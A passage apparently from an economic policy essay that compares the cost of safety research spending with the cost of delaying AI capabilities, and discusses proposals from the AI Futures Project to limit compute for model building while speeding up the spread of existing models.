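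This is the value of removing the risk, not the amount of money needed to remove it. The yearly budget of $100 billion that Jones suggests comes to just under $300 per American. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if each year's spending lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 34,000. A year's delay costs far more. At γ = 2 with a twenty-year lag, the later gains it gives up are worth about 29% of a year's consumption, or $16,000 per American. The budget would therefore be better value than a year's delay if it reduced the risk by even a small fraction as much.

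But money cannot fully replace time. In Gan's model, giving safety research twenty times as much compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast, so a year of ordinary progress would still take more than four months. Some experiments also need a model that does not yet exist. Safety spending can shorten a delay, and may make it unnecessary if the remaining problems are easy.

Another approach is to delay a dangerous capability while shortening the lag between its arrival and its benefits. If governments delayed the capability by a year but also cut the lag from twenty years to nineteen, the danger would arrive a year later and the gains would still arrive on their original date. Before the next model exists, governments can start to shorten the lag by paying for more clinical trials, connecting power stations to the grid faster and helping hospitals adopt systems that have already passed their tests.

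Some proposals for slowing AI would also help it spread. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave little for building stronger models but give customers more access to existing ones. The group also suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule similarly restricts one dangerous use of a model without stopping customers from using it for other things.

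Safe uses are often hard to separate from dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project warns, for example, that companies could evade a limit on research by having a customer generate training data and then buying it, so inspectors would need to check what customers were doing for the companies. If AI spreads faster, its developers will also earn more money, which they could spend on building the next dangerous model sooner unless the limits on capability hold.
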